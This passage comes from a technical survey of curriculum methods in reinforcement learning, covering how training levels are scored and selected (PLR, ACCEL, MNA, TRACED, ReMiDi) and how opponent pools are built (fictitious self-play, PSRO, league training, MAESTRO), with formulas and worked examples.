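With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. With p = 0.9 it is 0.2, and with p = 1 it is 0. Robust PLR therefore uses new levels only for scoring and updates the student only on stored ones. Jiang and colleagues found that the student did better on human-designed mazes and racing circuits than with the original PLR, despite learning from less data. Selection alone also produced fairly realistic tracks. The highest-scoring random tracks had sharp turns and resembled real circuits more closely than PAIRED's did.

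Monette and colleagues observe, however, that in practice replay methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels, which the robust variant does not allow. Jiang and colleagues replaced PLR's random generator with PAIRED's trained one. The resulting method, REPAIRED, recovered much of the complexity that PAIRED's race tracks had lost.

### ACCEL: editing levels that worked

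PLR still depends on the random generator, so a particular arrangement of walls may take a very long time to appear. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an editing step. It takes levels from the store, makes small random changes such as adding or removing a wall, has the student play the edited levels, and keeps those that score well. A long corridor that would almost never appear by chance can then grow a few cells at a time, as long as the intermediate versions score well enough to stay in the store.

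POET also created obstacle courses by mutation, but it admitted a course only if a walker's score fell within a hand-set range. ACCEL uses estimated regret instead, so the standard changes as the student improves. XLand's training system filtered each proposed task with three tests.

ACCEL's edits are random, so progress can be slow. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) checked ACCEL's store of obstacle courses for a two-legged walker against thresholds for gap width, stump height, stair height and roughness. After 10,000 training updates, 79.2 per cent of the courses exceeded no threshold. After 20,000 updates, 90.8 per cent exceeded exactly one, and no course exceeded two.

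### Estimating regret with a single student

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they need another estimate of regret. Most estimates use the student's value network, which predicts the return from the current state onwards. If V̂(s) is the prediction in state s, the prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

It is positive when events turn out better than the network predicted. **Positive value loss** (PVL) adds up the later errors, gives distant ones less weight through a factor λ between 0 and 1, and averages the sums over the T steps of play, counting negative sums as zero:

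PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0).

**Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) compares the prediction with the highest return R_max that the student has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V̂(sₜ)).

MaxMC remembers past successes, so it depends less on how the student happens to play today.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed **learnability** in *No Regrets* (2024) as a selection score for tasks that end in either success or failure. If the student succeeds with probability p, learnability is p(1 − p), which is not meant to estimate regret. It is 0 at p = 0, 0.25 at p = 0.5, and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Monette and colleagues point out that this is the variance of the outcome, so it is highest when success and failure are equally likely.

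A simplified case shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, there is no discounting (γ = λ = 1), and the best policy always succeeds on a solvable level. Three levels look alike to the student, so its value network predicts 0.5 throughout each.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 if solvable, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
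| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

PVL gives its highest score to the third level, which the student has almost mastered, because successes there are frequent, each one exceeds the prediction by 0.5, and failures count as zero. MaxMC gives the second and third levels the same score because the student has succeeded at least once on both. Learnability is highest for the second level, but it is 0 for the first level whether that level is impossible or merely very hard.

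*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in practice. PVL and MaxMC give high scores only when returns are high, which screens out impossible levels but also favours levels that the student already solves often. Learnability avoids this bias, but measuring a success rate takes many attempts. A student that solves a level 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, which makes the level look impossible.

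### Scoring disappointment instead of success

Mead and colleagues proposed a score called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which is high when the student reaches a promising position and then wastes it. Let Bⱼ be the reward collected over the next j steps plus the value network's prediction at that point, suitably discounted. Over n steps, the estimate is

Ĝ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ) − Bₙ.

Suppose a maze has a locked door between the student and the goal. The predicted return starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 when the student picks up the key, but the student fails to find the door and the actual return is 0. The highest prediction was 0.8, so the estimate over the whole attempt is 0.8. PVL, under the same simplifications as in the table, gives 0 because the actual return never exceeded a prediction.

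The reasoning behind the formula is that the student could have repeated its steps up to the promising position and continued from there. The best policy must therefore do at least as well as the best outlook if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are correct. But real predictions can be too optimistic, which would give impossible levels high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones until the student first solves them. The final score averages Ĝ⁽ⁿ⁾ over different values of n and over the whole attempt.

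They combined MNA with DEGen, a new kind of trained generator that builds the maze while the student explores it, filling in each area only when the student sees it. A conventional generator receives a single score for a complete maze, so training has to identify which of its many decisions earned that score. DEGen receives a separate reward for each section, based on how the student performs until the next section appears. Like the generator in the robot-control case, DEGen acts during play, but it has only one student and so cannot favour one agent over another.

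In ordinary 13×13 mazes, PLR and ACCEL both did better with MNA than with PVL or MaxMC. DEGen started more slowly but finished level with the best replay methods or slightly ahead of them. The differences were larger in mazes with keys and locked doors. PLR did very badly there with PVL and MaxMC and much better with MNA, and selection by learnability also did poorly. DEGen performed best, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17×17 or 21×21, because random generation seldom produces a maze of that size that requires the key.

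These results are averages over eight runs and compare the methods after equal numbers of student updates. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, so its lead would be smaller if all the methods had equal computing time. In small mazes, DEGen may not be worth the extra time.

### TRACED: adding prediction errors and effects on other levels

Cho and colleagues kept ACCEL's editing loop and changed the score. They argue that PVL misses part of regret because a student may also misjudge what its actions will lead to. TRACED trains a separate network to predict the next observation and adds its average error, ATPL, to the estimate:

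estimated regret = PVL + α · ATPL.

TRACED also records whether estimated regret on the next replayed levels falls after the student trains on a given level. This measure, co-learnability, favours levels where training also helps the student on other levels. The system ranks levels by estimated regret plus β times co-learnability and picks each with probability proportional to 1/rank. With three levels, the probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, however far apart the raw scores are. Co-learnability is a rough measure because levels trained on together get equal credit for any improvement that follows.

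After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate on 12 unfamiliar mazes was 22 per cent higher than ACCEL's in relative terms. Training took 13.8 hours, compared with 12.9 for ACCEL. By then, TRACED also matched or beat the other methods' results after 20,000 updates. On six walking courses, it averaged 90 out of a maximum of 300, compared with ACCEL's 50, but it still scored below zero on courses of stairs or gaps. On very large mazes of 51×51 cells, TRACED solved 27 per cent after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20 per cent after 20,000, but the margins of error were about 23 and 25 points.

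Both additions seem to help. The average success rate on the 12 mazes was 70 per cent with both, 60 per cent without the prediction error and 50 per cent without co-learnability, but with only five runs per version, these figures carry considerable uncertainty. Prediction error alone is not a form of regret, since unpredictable surroundings may offer nothing to learn. When Cho and colleagues gave prediction error 100 times its normal weight, the success rate fell to 7 per cent.

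### Regret that training cannot reduce

Better estimates of regret do not help if regret is the wrong measure for choosing tasks. In a T-maze, the student walks up a corridor and turns left or right, with the goal on one side and nothing to indicate which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. A student that always turns left has a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. Tossing a coin gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret the student can achieve, however long it trains.

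In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) consider a generator that can produce both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal in an ordinary maze earns at most 0.9. Regret on the ordinary mazes therefore never exceeds 0.9, so the generator picks only T-mazes and the student may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, a problem they call regret stagnation. The theorem about solving every solvable level does not apply because no single policy can succeed in both T-mazes. The student still minimizes worst-case regret, but so do many other policies, including some that are useless outside the T-mazes.

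Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, chooses among those policies in stages. The student and the generator play the ordinary regret game to equilibrium. The method then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the selected levels and removes those levels from the game. The student and the generator play a new regret game on the remaining levels, where the student can change its behaviour only in other situations. Repeating this until no levels are left keeps the original guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

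ReMiDi, the practical version, runs robust PLR for a set period, then starts a new store that rejects levels the student could not tell apart from earlier ones. Beukman and colleagues tested it on a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The student can see the correct lever in some levels but has to guess in others, where the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing at random leaves a regret of almost 20 on the guessing levels, while regret on the visible ones cannot exceed 2. Robust PLR therefore trained its student almost entirely on guessing levels, and the student failed even when it could see the correct lever. The student trained with ReMiDi guessed equally well and always pulled the correct lever when it could see it. In a similar test with four simulated robots, students trained with ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344, and those trained with robust PLR scored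 between −50 and 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In most of those, a single policy can do well on every level, and inaccurate regret estimates also make training less likely to focus on the worst cases. ReMiDi has to know which observation sequences each level can produce, which is easy to compute in a small maze but may be impractical elsewhere.

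Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem, because a student that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, which gives p(1 − p) its maximum value of 0.25. A safer score would measure whether practice on a level improves anything. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, use such a score to reward their generator, SHED. The student plays a fixed set of evaluation levels before and after training on a proposed level. The generator's reward is the total improvement minus a penalty for uneven progress, so repeated T-mazes would bring it no reward. Because every score requires training the student and evaluating it twice, SHED also trains a model to simulate how students respond, which gives the generator extra examples.

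### When the student stops learning

A level can also keep a high score because the student has lost some of its ability to learn. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) examined PLR on Kinetix, a collection of physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. As tasks became more complex, the student's network weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its value predictions no longer reliably ranked good outcomes above bad ones. On the most complex tasks, PVL stayed high even though the student rarely solved the levels and their learnability was low.

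The student and the curriculum affect each other because PVL depends on the student's own predictions. When those predictions get worse, the selection of levels also gets worse, and the student's next training data may be less useful. This feedback problem is separate from that of a student that trains well but faces a different mixture of levels at test time.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept PLR's selection rule and changed how the student learns. They limited the size of the network's weights and had the value network predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to large errors. Success rates and returns rose at all three degrees of complexity. The selected levels had about as many parts as before, so the student was not just getting simpler tasks. On the most complex tasks, limiting the weights accounted for most of the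 gain.

The difference widened over time. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended training from two billion to five billion steps, the ordinary student's return on the simplest tasks fell, while the stabilised student's continued to rise. They also switched the training levels from small to medium and back to small, testing throughout on human-designed medium tasks. After the return to small levels, the ordinary student lost much of its gains, while the stabilised student kept more.

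The same changes helped all three methods (ACCEL, selection by learnability and domain randomisation). Domain randomisation never adapts its levels to the student, so at least part of the problem must come from long reinforcement learning runs in general. The experiments do not show how much adaptive selection adds to the problem, and they cover only Kinetix and one training algorithm, PPO. They still make selection rules harder to compare, because when a rule appears to have run out of useful levels, the student may instead have lost the ability to learn from them.

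## How the pool of opponents is built and sampled

When the map and rules are fixed, the opponent is the only part of the task left to choose. In many games, strategies can't be ranked from weakest to strongest because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the strongest available opponent is not always the right choice. Methods for building an opponent pool differ in which policies they store, how they sample the next opponent, and how much extra training and testing they need.

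### How self-play can cycle

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training against its latest copy and finds the best response each time. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so training appears to work, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

Exploitability measures this failure as the average return that a best-response opponent gets against a policy. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, every version in the cycle has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value. For example, a policy that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

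Real agents usually change more gradually. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO shift action probabilities a little at a time. But *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play if nothing restrains them.

### Fictitious self-play

One remedy is to train against every past version instead of only the latest. This idea, called fictitious play, dates from 1951, and *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) turned it into a machine-learning method. The pool holds a frozen copy of each past version. Before each game, the system draws one at random, with equal probability, and the student plays the whole game against it. Once the student has learned a good response to this mixture, the system adds a frozen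 copy of the student to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the next version plays paper. Against a pool of one rock and one paper, paper wins half its games and draws the rest, while scissors only breaks even, so the next version plays paper again. Scissors then does as well as paper, and if the tie is broken in its favor, it enters the pool three times before rock is worth playing again. The newest version still switches from one move to another, but less and less often, and the pool approaches an equal mix of the three moves.

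The mixture of policies in the pool therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the newest version can remain as exploitable as earlier ones. To play the mixture, a player must either draw a policy from the pool before each game or learn to imitate the average policy. Neural fictitious self-play, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), learns to imitate the average and came close to an equilibrium in a small poker game.

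Frozen policies are easy to store, but training against them takes a lot of compute. Each new version requires the student to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem, and the mixture may need many versions to converge. Much of the play is also wasted. If the pool holds 100 versions, sampled uniformly, and the student always beats 90 of them, it learns almost nothing from about 90% of its games.

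### Giving difficult opponents more games

Prioritised fictitious self-play keeps the same pool but draws difficult opponents more often. It comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. If the student beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets the weight

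f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ,

and its share of the games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents.

Take p = 2 and three opponents that the student beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing by 0.90 gives the shares in the third column:

| Student's win rate | Equal shares | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
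|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Sampling opponents equally trains the student to do well on average, but it can still lose badly to one rare strategy. The squared weighting makes the student face that strategy more often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends prioritised sampling because it still includes old strategies while favouring the more challenging ones.

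An opponent that wins every game may be too strong to learn from. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also used the weight x(1 − x), where x is the student's win rate against the opponent, to favour opponents of about the student's own strength. The learnability score for levels uses the same expression. MAESTRO uses estimated regret instead of the win rate.

The system has to keep an up-to-date win rate for every opponent. An opponent that the student always beats has a weight of zero and drops out of training. If the student later forgets how to beat it, training games will not reveal the problem, so AlphaStar ran separate evaluation matches throughout training.

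### Policy-space response oracles

Prioritised sampling uses only the student's results against each opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also use the stored policies' results against one another. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds an approximate best response, usually reinforcement learning.

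1. The system plays the stored policies against each other and records the average returns in a payoff table.
2. It treats the table as a small game in which each player's move is to pick one of the stored policies, and computes a mixture for that game. The standard choice is a Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. It freezes the new policy, adds it to the pool and fills in the missing entries of the table.

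In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the first policy PSRO adds is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the game restricted to those two policies plays only paper, and PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. The search ends there only because the pool contains every pure strategy in the game. A larger game has too many pure strategies to list, so PSRO is practical only if a small selection is enough.

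PSRO becomes a simpler method if step 2 uses a different mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy produces the rock-paper-scissors cycle, and weighting all the frozen policies equally gives fictitious play.

An equilibrium mixture can give some stored policies zero probability. After the second step of the example, rock has zero weight, so a policy trained at that point gets no practice against it. In a complex game, a policy trained this way may do badly when an opponent departs from equilibrium play. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability.

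Filling in the table adds to the computation. With 100 policies for each of two players, the table has 10,000 entries, and one more policy per player adds another 201. Each entry takes many games to estimate. Every new policy may also have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation. It trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, using slightly outdated copies of the others, and does not use the full table.

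### League training

In the methods so far, every agent tries to win against the whole mixture. AlphaStar's league also includes agents trained to find weaknesses in others. Google DeepMind (2019) compares them to a StarCraft player's practice partners, who help the player improve by exposing flaws, even if they could not beat anyone else.

The league is both a population and an opponent pool. Twelve agents keep learning, and from time to time the system adds frozen copies of them to the pool as new players. All twelve start from a policy trained to imitate human games, and they have three different roles:

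- **Main agents** (three, one for each of StarCraft's playable races) try to beat everyone. They play 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players, using prioritised sampling. The other 15 per cent are against main players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** (three) look for weaknesses in the current main agents. One that rarely wins may practise on older versions first. After beating all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or running out of time, it joins the pool as a frozen copy and starts again from the imitation policy.
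- **League exploiters** (six) look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They restart only some of the time.

Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, or almost 17,000 chip-days in total. The league produced nearly 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players, but imitation alone had already placed the agents above 84 per cent, so this result does not isolate the effect of the league.

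In smaller experiments that compared the training methods more directly, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play produced highly rated agents that were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions. In the full run, main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as the main agents becoming more robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters got worse at finding weaknesses. The main agents also improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies, which supports the first explanation.

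Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared pool methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both sides playing the same character. Each method started from a policy trained against the game's built-in opponent. The table gives the best Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

| Method | Training steps, left / right player (millions) | Best Elo, left / right player |
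|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 |

In independent learning, two PPO agents train against each other. PSRO and the league did much better, but the league used about 14 times as many steps. Ding stopped independent learning when its ratings levelled off, so more steps alone would probably not have closed the gap. Fictitious self-play used five times as many steps as independent learning and did no better, so training against a pool does not always help.

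### Pools of programs

In recent systems, a language model writes each policy as a program. A new program can differ completely from the previous one, whereas training changes a neural network in small steps.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps PSRO's loop but replaces reinforcement learning with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reads the rules and the code of the most important programs in the current mixture, then writes a new program to beat them. In one version, it revises a losing program up to ten times. The paper tests the result in 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 bots that people had written for competitions.

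A player that throws at random breaks even against every bot. The mixture of programs from the revising version won by 160 points on average and lost by 38 to the bot it did worst against. A neural PSRO baseline did worse than random play, losing by 109 on average and by 423 at worst. But a contextual regret minimiser, an older kind of learning algorithm trained through self-play, did slightly better than the programs on both measures, winning by 165 on average and losing by 16 at worst. The programs did much better than this particular neural baseline, but that isn't enough to show that a pool was necessary.

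Systems of this kind also need a rule for admitting programs to the pool. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) revises a new program until it wins more than 60 per cent of its games against the pool. A rule based only on winning may fill the pool with variations on one good idea, so other systems also use novelty as a criterion.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared three rules for admitting opponents to the pool in Car Tag, a chase on an unlimited plane. The pursuer is faster but has a wide turning circle, while the evader is slower but can turn freely. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side under each rule.

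- The vanilla variant keeps one program per side. The model sees both programs and the result of their match, and tries to improve one of them. This is plain self-play with code.
- Novelty search keeps every program that the language model judges to be new compared with its closest neighbours in the archive, however badly it plays.
- The quality-diversity variant also keeps every new idea. If a program is too similar to one already stored, the two compete and only the better one stays.

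In a tournament between the best programs from each method, only the quality-diversity variant rated highly as both pursuer and evader, while the vanilla variant produced the highest-rated evader. Novelty search produced competent pursuers but weak evaders. These differences were not statistically significant. As a control, Dharna and colleagues prompted the model for new programs without including how the old ones had performed, and it still produced good pursuers. They suggest that the model had already learned many suitable control methods from textbooks and public code.

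The variants differed more in the range of programs they found. Dharna and colleagues placed all the programs on a map of 625 cells by code similarity and recorded the best performance in each cell. The quality-diversity variant had the highest average over the whole map. The vanilla variant filled fewer cells, and novelty search filled many cells with weak programs. The best pursuers planned ahead by searching possible moves, while the best evaders just predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away.

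Programs with different code can still play the same way. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in code and in play separately in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. Each warrior tries to be the last one running by overwriting the others' instructions so that they crash.

The pool begins with one warrior. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini proposes changes to existing programs, and an evolutionary search looks for a warrior that does well in a battle that includes all the previous champions. The winner joins the pool. Every stored opponent takes part at once, so none are sampled at random. As the pool grows, the battles get larger and each new champion has less effect on the next search.

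Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human warriors, but a single specialist managed only 28 per cent on average. A group of specialists can therefore score well collectively even if none of them is strong individually.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the multi-round version from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human warriors that had not been used in their evolution. The share they beat or tied with rose over the rounds, and one of the best champions reached 85 per cent. Evolving new warriors against up to ten previous champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent. But the champions also became more general when each round used only the latest one, so a changing opponent seems to account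 for part of the improvement.

Over the rounds, champions from separate runs also became more alike in their results against the human warriors, while their code remained as varied as before. This convergence is weak and shows up only across many runs, but it means that collecting champions from independent runs may add less strategic variety to a pool than the differences in their code would indicate.

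### The case for plain self-play

Pool methods became popular on the assumption that ordinary policy-gradient self-play fails in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had simply tuned it badly. The methods they favour include an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and limit how far the policy can move in one update. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy as

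πₜ₊₁ = arg max_π [E(q) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)].

E(q) is the expected value of the policy's actions, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If ρ gives every action equal probability, the second term pulls the new policy towards an even mixture, and the third keeps it close to the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that favours rock raises the expected value of paper, but these two terms stop the agent from switching entirely to paper. They therefore dampen the cycle without a store of past opponents.

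Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and on four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They tried 50 settings for every combination of game and algorithm, then ran the best five again from fresh starting points, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

PPO and two similar methods were the least exploitable overall. Neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most of the games, although it reached an equilibrium in some runs of one version of Hex. The comparison covers only the original forms of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, and it stops after 10 million steps, when the policies may still have been improving. Four of the five games are also very similar. The comparison shows that well-tuned self-play is a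 serious competitor, but not whether newer or longer-trained pool methods would beat it.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test in a card game. PPO won 43.5 per cent of games against the toughest scripted opponent after training against its current policy, and 40.6 per cent after training against saved copies of itself. A likely reason is that older copies give the student more variety but less pressure to improve.

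*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tried plain self-play on a much larger game. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid of up to 23×23 cells, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture the opponent's base. The agent trained only against its current self, without imitating human games, and received 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Training started with the two bases close together and placed them further apart as the agent improved.

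After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent was superhuman. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learning agent that used human games, hand-designed rewards and a small population.

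For the deployed agent, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. In three large runs, the averaged weights were stronger than the latest weights at every comparison after the first few thousand updates, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest, but did not test directly, that averaging preserves responses to strategies the agent no longer meets in self-play. If so, it may provide some of the benefit of an opponent pool with almost no extra computation.

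They also did not train the same agent with a pool for comparison. The result shows that superhuman play in Generals.io does not require a pool, but adding one might still help. They did not train an exploiter against the finished agent either. One top player had 256 games to find a reliable weakness and still lost most of them, but a trained exploiter can search through far more games, and such attacks have beaten superhuman Go programs.

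## Choosing the environment and the opponent together

Choosing the level and the opponent by separate rules works badly when an opponent's strength depends on the map. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an empty room may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while a map full of winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore scores levels and opponents in pairs.

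### What separate choices miss

Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented game that has three opponents and four levels. The entries are the student's regret.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

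If the level and the opponent are chosen separately, the student gets level 3, which has the highest average, and opponent C. That pair has a regret of 0.4. Searching the whole table instead leads to opponent A on level 1, where the regret is 0.6.

The averages don't reveal this pair, because level 1 ties for the lowest average of any level and A ties for the lowest of any opponent. The student copes with level 1 against most opponents and with A on most levels, and its weakness appears only when it faces A on level 1.

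Samvelyan and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained student. In both LaserTag and the racing game, they estimated its regret against every opponent in its pool on 16 random levels. The level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the highest-regret pair in either game. This is weaker evidence than the invented table, because each entry is a noisy estimate. With many pairs, noise will often give some other pair a higher estimate than the pair chosen by averages, even if level and opponent do not interact.

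### The formal setting

The formal model is an underspecified partially observable stochastic game, written as

⟨n, A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩.

Here n is the number of players, and S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. T gives the probabilities of the next state, I determines what each player observes, R gives each player's reward, and γ is the discount factor. Θ contains the possible settings of the free parameters. T depends on these settings, so the same action can have different results on different levels. With n = 1, this is the single-agent model that Dennis and colleagues used. The definition also covers cooperative games and games with more than two players, but MAESTRO is for two competitors.

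The goal is a policy whose worst regret, over all levels and all opponents, is as small as possible:

π ∈ arg min_π max_(θ, π′) [V(π*; θ, π′) − V(π; θ, π′)].

This objective differs from the single-agent one only in taking the maximum over pairs of a level θ and an opponent π′. The standard is much harder to meet because π* is the best policy for one particular pair, so it can exploit habits of the opponent that the student cannot know before the game starts. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy against an opponent that always plays rock earns 1 per round, while a student that mixes its moves equally earns 0 on average. The student's regret is therefore 1 against any opponent that always makes the same move, and no fixed policy has lower worst-case regret. As with the T-maze, training cannot remove this part of the regret.

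### How MAESTRO trains its student

MAESTRO combines an opponent pool with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which stores high-regret levels and replays them. Each opponent in the pool is a frozen copy of the student with its own archive of levels.

1. The system picks an opponent from the pool.
2. A coin toss decides between a stored level and a new one. In the experiments, each had a probability of 0.5.
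3. If the toss calls for a stored level, the system takes one from this opponent's archive, and the student plays it and learns from the result. If it calls for a new level, the random generator supplies one, and the student plays it without learning.
4. The system estimates the student's regret and updates the opponent's archive, which keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
5. After many games, the system freezes a copy of the student and adds it to the pool with an empty archive.

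The separate archives solve a problem PLR has in plain self-play, where an old score comes from a game against an opponent that no longer exists. Scores can still go out of date because the student changes, so the replay rule also gives some weight to levels it has not used recently.

In step 1, the system looks up the highest regret in each archive and favours the opponent whose archive contains the highest value of all:

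arg max_(π′ ∈ B) max_(θ ∈ Λ(π′)) regret(θ, π′).

B is the pool and Λ(π′) is the archive that belongs to opponent π′. To keep the other opponents in training, the system gives each of the N opponents a probability of at least λ/N. The favoured opponent gets the rest, which is

(N − λ(N − 1)) / N.

Suppose the pool holds five opponents, λ is 0.1 as in the experiments, and the highest regrets in the five opponents' archives are 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The second opponent has the highest regret, so it is chosen with probability (5 − 0.4)/5 = 0.92. Each of the other four is chosen with probability 0.1/5 = 0.02. The third opponent's probability would still be 0.02 if its highest regret were 0.69 instead of 0.5.

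The choice of opponent is sensitive to errors, because one overestimated level can direct 92 per cent of the games to a single opponent. In LaserTag, MAESTRO uses the MaxMC estimate, which is based on the student's best return so far, so a lucky win can keep a score high long afterwards. The choice of level is less sensitive, because the system draws from the whole archive and high-scoring levels are just more likely to be drawn.

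If the game had a single level, MAESTRO would become a form of prioritised fictitious self-play that uses regret instead of win rate. With a single frozen opponent, it would become robust PLR.

### What the theorem covers

The guarantee relies on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which applies to games where players lack some information. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as it can on average, given what it knows and how likely the alternatives are. Samvelyan and colleagues consider a version of the game in which the opponent knows the level, as it might after playing the map many times, while the student gets only its normal observations. They prove that if training reaches equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the student's policy is part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of this modified game, over a distribution of levels that maximises regret.

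In games where both players can see everything, knowing the level gives the opponent no advantage. A corollary shows that the student then plays a Nash equilibrium on every level in the final curriculum, but it does not cover levels that have dropped out.

Nobody has shown that training reaches the equilibrium, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open the conditions for convergence. Monette and colleagues' doubts about the single-agent case apply here too. Their own convergence result requires a fixed set of levels, but MAESTRO keeps adding levels and opponents.

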